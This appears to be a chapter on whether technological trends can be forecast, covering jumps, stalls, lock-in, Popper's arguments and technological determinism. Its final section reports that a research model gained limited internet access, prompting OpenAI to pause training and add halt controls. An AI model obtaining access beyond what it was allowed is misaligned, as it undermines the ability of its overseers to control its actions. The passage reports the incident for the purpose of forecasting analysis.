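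Features that go together can still change suddenly. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, grouped 271 societies from an improved version of the data and found two broad types instead of an even spread. Turchin and colleagues also found long periods of little change followed by large jumps, as well as steep declines in most places. A society's population is therefore a good guide to its government, but not to when either will next grow.

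The data provide evidence of a trend that Gould's random spread can't easily explain. Under random spread, rises and falls should be about equally common once societies are well above the minimum level of complexity, but *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that rises are more common. Turchin and colleagues suggest that war may drive the trend, since larger societies tend to defeat smaller ones, and that societies keep useful inventions even when they shrink. For example, people in Italy still had writing and coins after Rome fell. However, neighbouring societies copy and conquer one another, so the 414 societies provide far fewer than 414 independent tests.

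In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow reject the idea of stages, arguing that people have often tried out different political arrangements and abandoned them, and that some early cities had no rulers. Morris (2022), in *Stop Making Sense*, calls the book the most detailed rebuttal of social evolution this century, though he also criticises it. A correlation of 0.74 leaves plenty of room for exceptions such as a few cities without kings. These cities are a bigger problem for the claim that every society must pass through the same sequence.

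### The lost tools of Tasmania

Some societies seem to have lost technology. In Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer compared, archaeologists have found bone tools at older sites but not at those from the last few thousand years.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to keep its skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and do better. A larger population has more lucky learners, so the average skill changes each generation by

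−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 7 times β, about 620 learners are enough to maintain the skill. If α is 9 times β, it takes about 4,500. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people, so by this model it would have kept the easier skill and slowly lost the harder one.

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes Bentley and O'Brien's objections that the result may depend on an unusual assumption about how often exceptional learners appear, and on people being very good at choosing whom to copy. Others dispute that Tasmanian technology declined at all. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made stone tools, clothes and canoes that were more complex. It also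 reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier ones. The planes improved over the generations when each person could copy one predecessor, but not when each could copy two or four, perhaps because people then had too much to remember.

Evidence from real toolkits is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Analyses of hunter-gatherers, who are a closer match for the Tasmanians, have often found no such effect.

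Even if Henrich is right, his model doesn't predict that the modern world will lose its technology, since billions of people can now learn from one another. But N is the number of people learning a particular skill, so a technique that only a few hundred specialists practise could still be lost.

### Keyboards and reactors

Societies can also keep a technology for reasons that have little to do with its quality. The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985. Its layout dates from 1870s typewriters, whose type bars jammed easily. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew, so QWERTY outlasted the jamming problem. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout was so much faster that retraining paid for itself within ten days.

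Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the tests were badly designed and that August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had probably been involved in them. A government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists, and ergonomic studies suggested that his layout was only a few per cent faster. This weakens the claim that people are stuck with a bad keyboard, but not the claim that the order of the letters is an accident, because if several layouts are about equally good, quality can't explain why one of them won.

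Brian Arthur, who proposed that technologies grow by combination, modelled this kind of process with an urn that starts with one red ball and one white. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to have settled anywhere between 0 and 100%. An observer who saw only the later draws would find a stable trend and could extend it successfully, even though luck in the first few draws had decided the result. If people favour the leading technology more strongly than in this example, one colour ends up filling nearly the whole urn.

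Nuclear power may be a more expensive case of contingency. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, became dominant largely because the US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines. American companies gained experience from the naval programme, and government support helped them sell the design at home and in Europe before rival designs had matured. Britain and France had built gas-cooled reactors, and Canada had developed a heavy-water reactor. France switched to light water in 1969, and most of the world's reactors now use it.

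Cowan thought that another design might have been better than light water for power stations, but we can't check, because nobody built and improved the alternatives on the same scale. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors had long delays and large cost overruns, which counts against the idea that light water won only by luck. Canada has kept its heavy-water design, so light water's early lead didn't eliminate every competitor.

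### Which level recurs

General functions recur more often than particular forms. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood to eat. The woodpecker uses its beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Natural selection favoured getting at the grubs, but each animal's evolutionary history determined how it did so, since birds have no teeth and primates have no beaks. Inventions show the same pattern. Joseph Swan in England developed an electric lamp with a carbon filament at about the same time as Thomas Edison, but Swan made his filaments from treated cotton while Edison settled on bamboo.

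However, almost anything recurs if the description is broad enough. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings are built differently, and Blount and colleagues ask whether this should count as convergence or as three different solutions. Similarly, whether khipus count as a second case of writing depends on how broadly writing is defined. Forecasters therefore have to choose beforehand how broadly to describe the outcome they are predicting.

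As with lighting, the form a technology takes also affects the rate. In 1950, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that several countries would generate electricity from nuclear fission, whatever reactor design they chose. But how much they generated depended partly on what that design cost to build and whether people trusted it.

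## Jumps, stalls and reversals

Extrapolation fails when a trend breaks, so a forecaster needs to know how often trends break and whether there is usually any warning. The research group AI Impacts collected sudden advances from the history of technology to gauge how likely they are in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators.

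### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers measured each jump by how long the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so they arrived 95 years early. They called a jump large if it measured at least 100 years.

Some jumps of that size mean very little. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, probably because his crew had experience and knew where they were going. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts this as 1,465 years of progress. AI Impacts therefore also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called those that did robust. It found 39 large jumps, 14 of them robust. Those 14 came from only ten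 events, because one event can affect several trends.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially. But the growth of the largest British warships, used as a proxy for ships in general, was closer to hyperbolic. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

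Measuring jumps in years of normal progress makes them look much smaller in fast-moving fields. A sudden tenfold improvement is worth about 230 years if the quantity normally grows by 1% a year, but less than six years if it grows by 50%. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in computer chess or image recognition, but far smaller jumps could still take everyone by surprise. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, for example, a ten-year jump would have to multiply it by about 250 million.

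### Explosives and the Atlantic cable

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. In 1945 the Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight of TNT, an increase of about 11 more doublings. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and estimates about 7,000 years.

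The first atomic bombs may have brought no jump in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,000 in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $17,000, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough, since the figure for TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable is a similar case. Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took at least nine days. That August, Queen Victoria sent President Buchanan 98 words by cable in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates that for a 140-character message, a length chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", the cable brought a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress. The cable failed within weeks, and its replacement in 1866 brought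 another jump of 1,335 years.

At the speed of the Queen's greeting, the first cable would have been slower than a ship for any message over about 1,400 words. Buchanan's reply was faster, at 149 words in ten hours according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At that speed, a ship would have been faster only for messages over about 3,200 words.

People had also been sending telegrams over land for years, so the jump came partly from looking only at the Atlantic. A broader measure is the information a link can carry per second multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years in this measure between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since found errors in the analysis but thinks the conclusion still holds.

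### How common jumps are

Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts (2019) studied, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. We should expect a lower share among technologies in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It describes its sample as heavily skewed and treats the 32% as an upper bound.

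Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big jump, and guessed that a third of those, or 4 of the 50 (8%), would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. The sample is fairer, but Sempere measured jumps less rigorously, mostly by reading each technology's Wikipedia entry and using personal judgement. Even if every judgement was right, the sample is so small that the true share of big jumps could be anywhere from about 13% to 38%.

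Both studies suggest that a given trend has around a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year, or about 5% over fifty years. This estimate could be too high because AI Impacts chose promising cases, or too low because its average includes centuries in which very little happened. Most of the jumps it found came after 1800. When large, robust jumps did occur, they accounted for an average of 14% of all the progress in a trend.

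### Which jumps people could have foreseen

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Someone who watched only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning of this jump. But planes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, and they couldn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. A forecaster who followed their range could have roughly predicted the jump. The jump in speed with intercontinental missiles was also predictable, because a missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to coast across an ocean, so the first one was bound to be much faster than any plane.

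Physicists had thought a nuclear bomb plausible since about 1939, so well-informed people had six years' notice of a jump in explosive power that was not foreshadowed by a thousand years of data on explosives. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. They also need a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, so Grace argues that inventors couldn't have started with weak bombs and gradually improved them. A commenter objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the force of only ten tons of TNT. However, its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

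Theory can also lead to wrong predictions. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. By the 1980s, physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin, an advance that would have taken 140 years at the earlier rate.

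After that discovery, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 the change coincided with a jump. Grace made this count quickly and thinks it needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump shouldn't assume that growth will return to its old pace. Hanson's changes of growth mode would then be the same pattern in the whole economy.

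### Travel speed

Jumps can also lead to long stalls. The Egyptians raised the record for the tallest structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 in roughly a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Air travel speeds have stalled for a much shorter time, but after faster growth. The record speed for carrying a person across the Atlantic rose from 288 knots in 1945 to 1,035 in 1973, when Concorde first made the crossing. It doubled about every 15 years. If that trend had continued, the record would be about 11,600 knots in 2026, fast enough to fly from London to New York in about 15 minutes. Airliners instead cruise at about 490 knots, much as they did in the 1960s. AI Impacts notes that an airliner built in 1965 set the record for a subsonic crossing in 1979.

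The main obstacle to faster passenger flight was cost. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Its sonic boom also kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Airlines retired it in 2003, so the fastest commercial flight across the Atlantic is now slower than it was in 1980. The speed record doesn't show this reversal, because a record can't fall. Reversals do show up in other measures, such as trade, which fell after 1914, and the cost of nuclear power, which rose.

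Aviation kept progressing in other ways. The number of airline passengers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, partly because tickets became cheaper. This growth doesn't confirm a prediction of ever faster travel, because predicting that travel will improve is different from predicting that it will get faster.

### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. In 1989 Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at more than 0.25 GHz. This was far too low, since the Pentium 4 reached 1.5 GHz in 2000. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) forecast on Intel's behalf that by 2010 a processor would have a billion transistors, or tiny electronic switches, and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The predicted speed was a slightly cautious extrapolation, since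 doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz gives about 34 GHz.

Intel's top desktop processor in 2010 had 1.17 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Core i7-980X Extreme*. Intel gave its clock speed as 3.33 GHz. Gelsinger was right about the number of transistors, but the clock speed he predicted was six to nine times too high.

The physical cause is easiest to see from the energy a transistor uses each time it switches, which is proportional to CV². C is the capacitance, or how much electric charge the circuit has to move per volt, and V is the voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor κ, typically about 1.4. C falls by κ and V² by κ², so the energy per switch falls by κ³. But κ² times as many transistors now fit on the chip, and each can switch κ times as fast. The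 chip's power therefore changes by a factor of

κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

Each generation of chips could have twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power. But designers raised clock speeds by more than 40% per generation, so power rose.

National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why this ended. When engineers lower the voltage at which a transistor turns on, more current leaks through it while it is off. The leakage rises about tenfold for every tenth of a volt. The turn-on voltage had once been about 0.8 volts, so halving it would increase the leakage 10,000-fold. An insulating layer inside the transistor also leaks once it is less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). By about 2004, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. With V fixed, the energy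 per switch falls only by κ, and the same calculation gives

κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ² ≈ 2

Processors' power use would double with every generation. It was already approaching 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can handle, so designers stopped raising the clock speed.

In the same article, Gelsinger warned that if the trends continued, processors would need far too much power for any practical use, and he suggested putting several processors on one chip. He still predicted speeds of 20 to 30 GHz. According to AnandTech, Intel was still talking in 2002 about reaching 10 GHz, but by early 2004 it was promising an era of multi-core chips.

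Several simple processors can do more work with the same power than a single complicated one. A Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older 486 design would have been with the same manufacturing technology, but used 23 times as much power. For that power, 23 processors of the older design could do almost four times as much work as one Pentium 4, provided the work could be divided evenly. Often it can't be, and if a tenth of a job has to run on one processor, adding processors can't make the job more than ten times as fast.

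The performance of a single processor grew about 100-fold a decade until 2004. The National Research Council found that growth then slowed to about twofold a decade, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. Whether computing stalled therefore depends on the task. Old programs that use one processor at a time were affected, but developers of AI systems mostly avoided the slowdown because most of the calculations in training a neural network can be split among thousands of small processors working at the same time.

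### Choosing the measure after the fact

The engineer Shekhar Borkar described multi-core chips as continuing the performance trend "just through other means", according to Data Center Knowledge. That reasonably describes what engineers did, but the same argument can be used to defend almost any forecast after it fails. Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip, and people later used it to mean that computers get faster in general. Someone defending the trend can point to transistor counts when clock speed stalls, and to calculations per dollar if transistor counts stall.

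Suppose there are five plausible measures of progress, and each has an even chance of continuing its trend, independently of the others. The chance that at least one continues is 97%, so a defender who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always claim success. A critic looking for a stall has the same chance of finding one. Real measures tend to move together, so both chances are lower in practice, but picking the measure afterwards still makes either claim easier to support. Marchetti's defenders did this with energy when they combined the fuels differently after the forecast had failed.

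A commenter on Sempere's study made the same complaint about jumps, arguing that a historian with enough hindsight and enough variables can make anything look continuous. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them. Large ships, for example, developed gradually in Europe but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. This test seems right if the purpose is to prepare for a jump, though it means that the same event can be a jump for one group and not for another.

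Changing the measure is sometimes justified. Clock speed was a poor guide to what computers could do even while it was rising, because processors also differ in how much they do per clock cycle. But a forecaster should point this out before the trend breaks, and should fix in advance the measure, the data source, the date and the result that would count as failure. In 2001, for example, a forecaster could have written that the fastest desktop processor on sale at the end of 2010 would run at 20 GHz or more by its maker's specification, and that anything below 10 GHz would be a failure regardless of how many processors the chip contained. That forecast would have failed. A separate forecast about transistors would have succeeded without hiding that failure.

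This is harder when the measure itself becomes outdated, as AI benchmarks do. METR, for example, has added longer tasks as AI systems have improved. A forecaster can allow for this by naming someone with no stake in the forecast to choose a replacement, and by requiring the old and new tests to be run side by side for a while.

### Why broad trends are smoother, and when they aren't

Broad trends are often smoother than narrow ones because surprises in their parts partly cancel out. If a trend is the average of n equally important parts, the typical size of its yearly surprises is

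σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

σ is the typical surprise in one part, and ρ is the correlation between the parts. With 25 independent parts that each vary by 20%, the average varies by only 4%. People also move money and effort from methods that have stalled to ones that still work, as chip designers did. AI Impacts' data fit this picture loosely. Individual features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for everything else.

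Grace isn't sure that broader trends are smoother in general, because many of them are records rather than averages. A record depends only on the best technology at the time. If rockets are steadily improving faster than planes, the speed trend for each can be smooth, but the overall speed record will turn sharply upwards when a rocket overtakes the fastest plane.

Averaging also fails when the parts share a cause. If 25 parts each vary by 20% and the correlation between any two is 0.25, their average varies by almost 11%, and adding more parts can never bring that below 10%. Competing processor makers all used the same basic kind of transistor, so their clock speeds stalled together when the transistor's voltage stopped falling. Many measures of AI progress similarly depend on the supply of computing power. If that supply stopped growing, an index of 38 benchmarks would give much less protection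 than 38 independent benchmarks would.

A hard limit affects every method at once. Light would take about 19 milliseconds to travel in a straight line through a vacuum from London to New York, and a message takes about 30 through the fastest cables. The speed of a transatlantic message once jumped by the equivalent of two thousand years of progress, but it can never double again. No new technology will continue the old trend in speed, though engineers can still send more messages at once.

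Feedback can make a surprise grow. Suppose a technology gets one unit ahead of its trend. If nothing else changes, it will still be one unit ahead in ten years. But if being ahead helps people improve it faster, so that the lead grows by 20% a year, it will be more than six units ahead by then. A shortfall would grow in the same way, and later surprises of ordinary size would be too small to cancel either one.

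## Whether new knowledge and human choice can be forecast

Physicists could foresee nuclear weapons in 1939, but only because others had just discovered fission. A forecaster in 1930 would have had to predict the discovery itself. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting such discoveries is impossible, and concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

Popper's target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to predict what comes next. In the preface he argues as follows:

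1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base predictions, and historicism collapses.

Marxism was Popper's main example. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained in *Historical Laws* (1959) that he often couldn't tell who had held the views Popper was refuting. People who hold such views about technology are easier to find. Smart, for example, proposes to predict the next stage of a developing system from the number and order of its earlier stages.

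### Predicting a discovery

Popper thought it almost obvious that nobody can predict future knowledge, because describing a discovery fully would amount to making it. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had known clearly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

Popper accepted that this wasn't a proof, and offered one in *The Open Universe* (1982). He argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, predicting a result takes at least as much calculation as producing it, so the prediction is never ready before the result. He applied the same reasoning to whole societies.

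But one society can sometimes predict what another will learn. A British engineer visiting Japan in 1855 could safely have predicted that Japanese engineers would soon know how to build railways, because British engineers already did. Nobody can do this for knowledge that no society has yet, which matters most for predicting technology over fifty years.

Forecasters can also predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that we largely cannot foresee future knowledge, but a vague forecast can still be right. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release the energy of atoms, and countries later fight wars with "atomic bombs". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, shortly after Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atomic nucleus,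 had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

Wells got the direction right and came remarkably close on the date, but he got the form wrong, since his bombs kept exploding for weeks. He made many forecasts, so one very good guess doesn't show that he had a reliable method, though it does show that a person can describe the effect of a discovery without making the discovery.

### Predicting the rate without the inventions

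The philosopher Peter Urbach concluded in *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* (1978) that none of Popper's arguments is valid. The easiest step to attack is the inference that history is unpredictable because new knowledge is, since a total can be predictable even when the events that make it up are not. Life insurers can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

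Suppose 1,000 teams are trying to make solar panels cheaper, and each has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that cuts the cost by 0.1%. Nobody knows which teams will succeed or what they will find. But if their chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that between about 81 and 119 teams will succeed, which would cut the cost by 8 to 11%. Now suppose progress depends on one team with a 10% chance of halving the cost. The average fall is 5%, but the actual fall will be either nothing or 50%, so the average is a poor forecast.

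Rates are therefore most predictable where progress consists of many small, independent improvements. The hindcasts of technology costs suggest this is fairly common, at least among technologies that were already getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond's method produced a forecast close to the 2023 price of solar panels without any information about how manufacturers would reduce it. Popper's argument fails for such a forecast, even though new knowledge certainly influenced the price.

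His argument is much stronger against forecasts of what people will do with the improvements. Someone who knew in 1965 how much transistors would cost in the future would still have had to invent the web browser to predict its effects on newspapers. A good forecast of how fast a quantity will improve is enough to predict when it will reach a given level, such as a certain price. To predict when something will be invented, a forecaster also has to know how the invention is related to that quantity.

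### Laws and trends

Popper's second objection doesn't depend on new knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought historicists confused laws with trends. A law holds everywhere and has the form "if X happens, Y will happen", while a trend is a fact about one place and period and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend.

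Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know the laws of motion and because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper argued that human society is none of these. He warned that a trend such as population growth might last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Von Foerster and colleagues published their population formula three years after Popper's book, and population growth stopped following it about ten years later.

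Knowing what a trend depends on can help predict when it will end. Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as Dennard's scaling rule required. The rule itself still held, so someone who knew it and tracked the voltage had a warning that they couldn't have got from extrapolating past clock speeds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Hudelson's (1980) reply that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. Wright's law resembles such a law because it makes falling costs conditional on production. It is more like a useful regularity than a law of physics, though, because the rate at which costs fall differs between technologies and a forecaster has to estimate it from each one's past.

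The philosopher Richard McDonough argues that Popper's argument about knowledge refutes theories like Marx's but not the historian Oswald Spengler's, which treats cultures as organisms that grow, mature and die. Popper's other objection applies better to theories of this kind. He pointed out that someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly. This objection is stronger against Smart, who has only one universe to observe, than against Spengler, who claimed to have several cultures to compare.

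### Technological determinism

Even if we could predict what people will be able to build, we would still have to predict which of those things they will choose to build. Technological determinists think people have less choice than it seems. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology develops in a roughly fixed order in any society interested in developing it, so the steam mill has to come after the hand mill and nuclear power after electricity.

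Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence: people often make the same invention at about the same time, most advances are small, and many scientists would be willing to predict the general capabilities of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. Simultaneous inventions are weak evidence, since the inventors usually share the same background knowledge. Scientists' willingness to predict is even weaker evidence, since fewer than half of the predictions Kahn and Wiener listed in the same year as Heilbroner's article came true.

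Heilbroner's explanation for the sequence is better than his evidence. Inventors can't go far beyond what their society knows or what its workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy about 1,700 years before James Watt. But a useful engine needed large iron cylinders that fitted closely around a piston, and Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to get them. Many other industries also had to change their products to suit the new machine. On this account, growing interdependence helps make later stages possible, because each stage needs more specialised industries to work together.

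This supports forecasting the order in which technologies appear far better than forecasting when they appear. Heilbroner did not think the timing could be predicted, and he admitted that some societies stop innovating. He also thought that society influences which technologies succeed. France and then Britain introduced interchangeable parts, but the system took hold in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

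Heilbroner made a similar distinction about technology's effects. Marx had written that the steam mill produces a society with the industrial capitalist. The Soviet Union had factories much like America's but no capitalists, so Heilbroner suggested that Marx should have written "industrial manager". He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats under either capitalism or communism. That forecast was fairly safe because it covered the jobs the machines would require and did not predict the political system.

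### When competition removes the choice

Heilbroner's constraints explain why technologies can't come early, but not why people adopt them once they become possible. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition favours societies with powerful technology, whatever their members would prefer. For example, a country that doesn't want firearms may be conquered by one that has them, or may adopt them to avoid conquest, and firearms spread in both cases.

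On this theory, individual choices can still matter a great deal, especially over short periods or within one country. Competition determines the outcome only if the technology gives an advantage, rivals are free to use it, and nobody can enforce an agreement not to use it.

The size of the advantage also affects the date. Suppose that 10% of an economy belongs to firms that use a new machine, and that these firms grow s percentage points a year faster than the rest. As in Fisher and Pry's model of substitution, the users' share then rises from 10% to 90% in

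ln(81)/s years

This takes 22 years with an advantage of 20 percentage points (s = 0.20) and 220 years with an advantage of two points, which is long enough for a war, a new law or a better machine to change the result. Competition can therefore make the direction of change predictable even when the date is almost completely uncertain.

Technological intelligence fits the theory best, because solving harder problems helps in almost any contest. Autonomy fits less clearly. A drone that can finish its mission alone has an advantage when an enemy jams its radio link, so armies have a reason to build that capacity. But commanders also want weapons that follow orders. Competition pushes people to let machines act alone only where waiting for a human would do more harm than the machines' mistakes.

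Economic competition encourages interdependence, because trade and specialisation make a country richer, but military competition discourages it, because relying on a rival is dangerous in a war. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has spent heavily on making its own. Dafoe's theory would support a more confident prediction of growing interdependence within each bloc than between them.

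### Forecasts that change what they predict

Companies also compete to keep up with forecasts. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that technological trends can persist partly because people expect them to, and used Moore's law as an example. A chip factory needs new machines, materials and designs to be ready at the same time, and hundreds of companies supply them. If everyone expects the next generation of chips in two years, each supplier has a reason to be ready by then, and a company that plans for three may lose its customers.

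From the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry set out its expectations for future chips in a joint roadmap. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with features 0.18 micrometres wide for 2001. Companies tried to beat the schedule, so the chips arrived in 1999, two years early.

Expectations can't be the whole explanation. Chips were following the trend before Moore published his forecast, and many of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts improved steadily without an industry-wide roadmap. Intel expected 20 GHz processors, but they would have produced too much heat. A shared forecast probably helps a trend continue more regularly, but it can't sustain one that has become impossible.

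A forecaster can sometimes allow for a forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose that publishing a forecast of T years makes an industry take 1 + T/2 years to develop a technology. A forecast of three years would be wrong, because the industry would then take two and a half, but a forecast of two years would be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists in a wide range of cases, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in people's behaviour.

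An official forecast can be impossible to get right if the government uses it to decide whether to halt AI training. Suppose AI will reach some dangerous ability in 2027, or in 2030 if the government halts training for three years. The government will order a halt only if the official forecast is earlier than 2028. If the forecast is 2027, the government halts training and the ability arrives in 2030. If the forecast is 2030, the government does nothing and the ability arrives in 2027. Any other date would also be wrong, even if the forecasters understood both the technology and the government perfectly. They could still publish two conditional forecasts, one with a halt and one without.

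Forecasts can also discourage people from deciding at all. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and connects that belief with anti-democratic politics. If voters think a technology will arrive whatever they do, they have little reason to debate whether they want it, and its arrival would then seem to confirm that they never had a choice.

### Technologies that people held back

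Societies have sometimes refused or restricted a technology they could have used, occasionally for a long time.

| Technology | What people did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking | Over 200 years, until foreign warships arrived in the 1850s |
| Steam vehicles on British roads | Parliament set a limit of 4 mph and required someone to walk ahead | 31 years for the speed limit, from 1865 to 1896 |
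| Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists agreed to stop until they had discussed the risks | About seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975 |
| Nuclear power in Austria | Voters rejected a finished power station by 50.5% to 49.5% | 48 years so far |
| Biological weapons | Governments banned them by treaty | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban for years |
| Cloning babies | Many countries banned it after scientists cloned a sheep | About 30 years, with no confirmed birth |

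These cases fit Dafoe's theory quite well. Japan had no nearby foreign rival that was likely to invade, and historians dispute how far it really gave up guns. Austria could get electricity from other sources, including neighbours with nuclear power. Cloning babies gives a country no military advantage. The Soviet Union thought that biological weapons might be useful and that it could hide them, which it did for a long time.

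When one country restrains a technology, progress usually moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Gunmakers in Europe kept improving firearms while Japan restricted them, and German and French engineers led the development of the car while Britain's speed limit was in force. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that every society must adopt a technology as soon as it can, but weaker evidence against a forecast for the whole world, which can still come true if someone keeps developing the technology. They are some of the best-known examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often attempts at restraint succeed.

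### The AI pauses and proposals of 2026

AI companies face strong competition, so they are a good test of whether anyone will slow down voluntarily. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

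The pauses show that a leading company can stop training without a government forcing it to, but they were too short to provide much evidence about the long-run trend. Even if the two pauses had stopped all progress at OpenAI for their full 25 days, a time horizon that doubles every 131 days would end up about 12% lower than otherwise, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. OpenAI also resumed once it had tighter controls, so the pauses are better evidence that companies will stop to fix a particular problem than that they will give up a lead.

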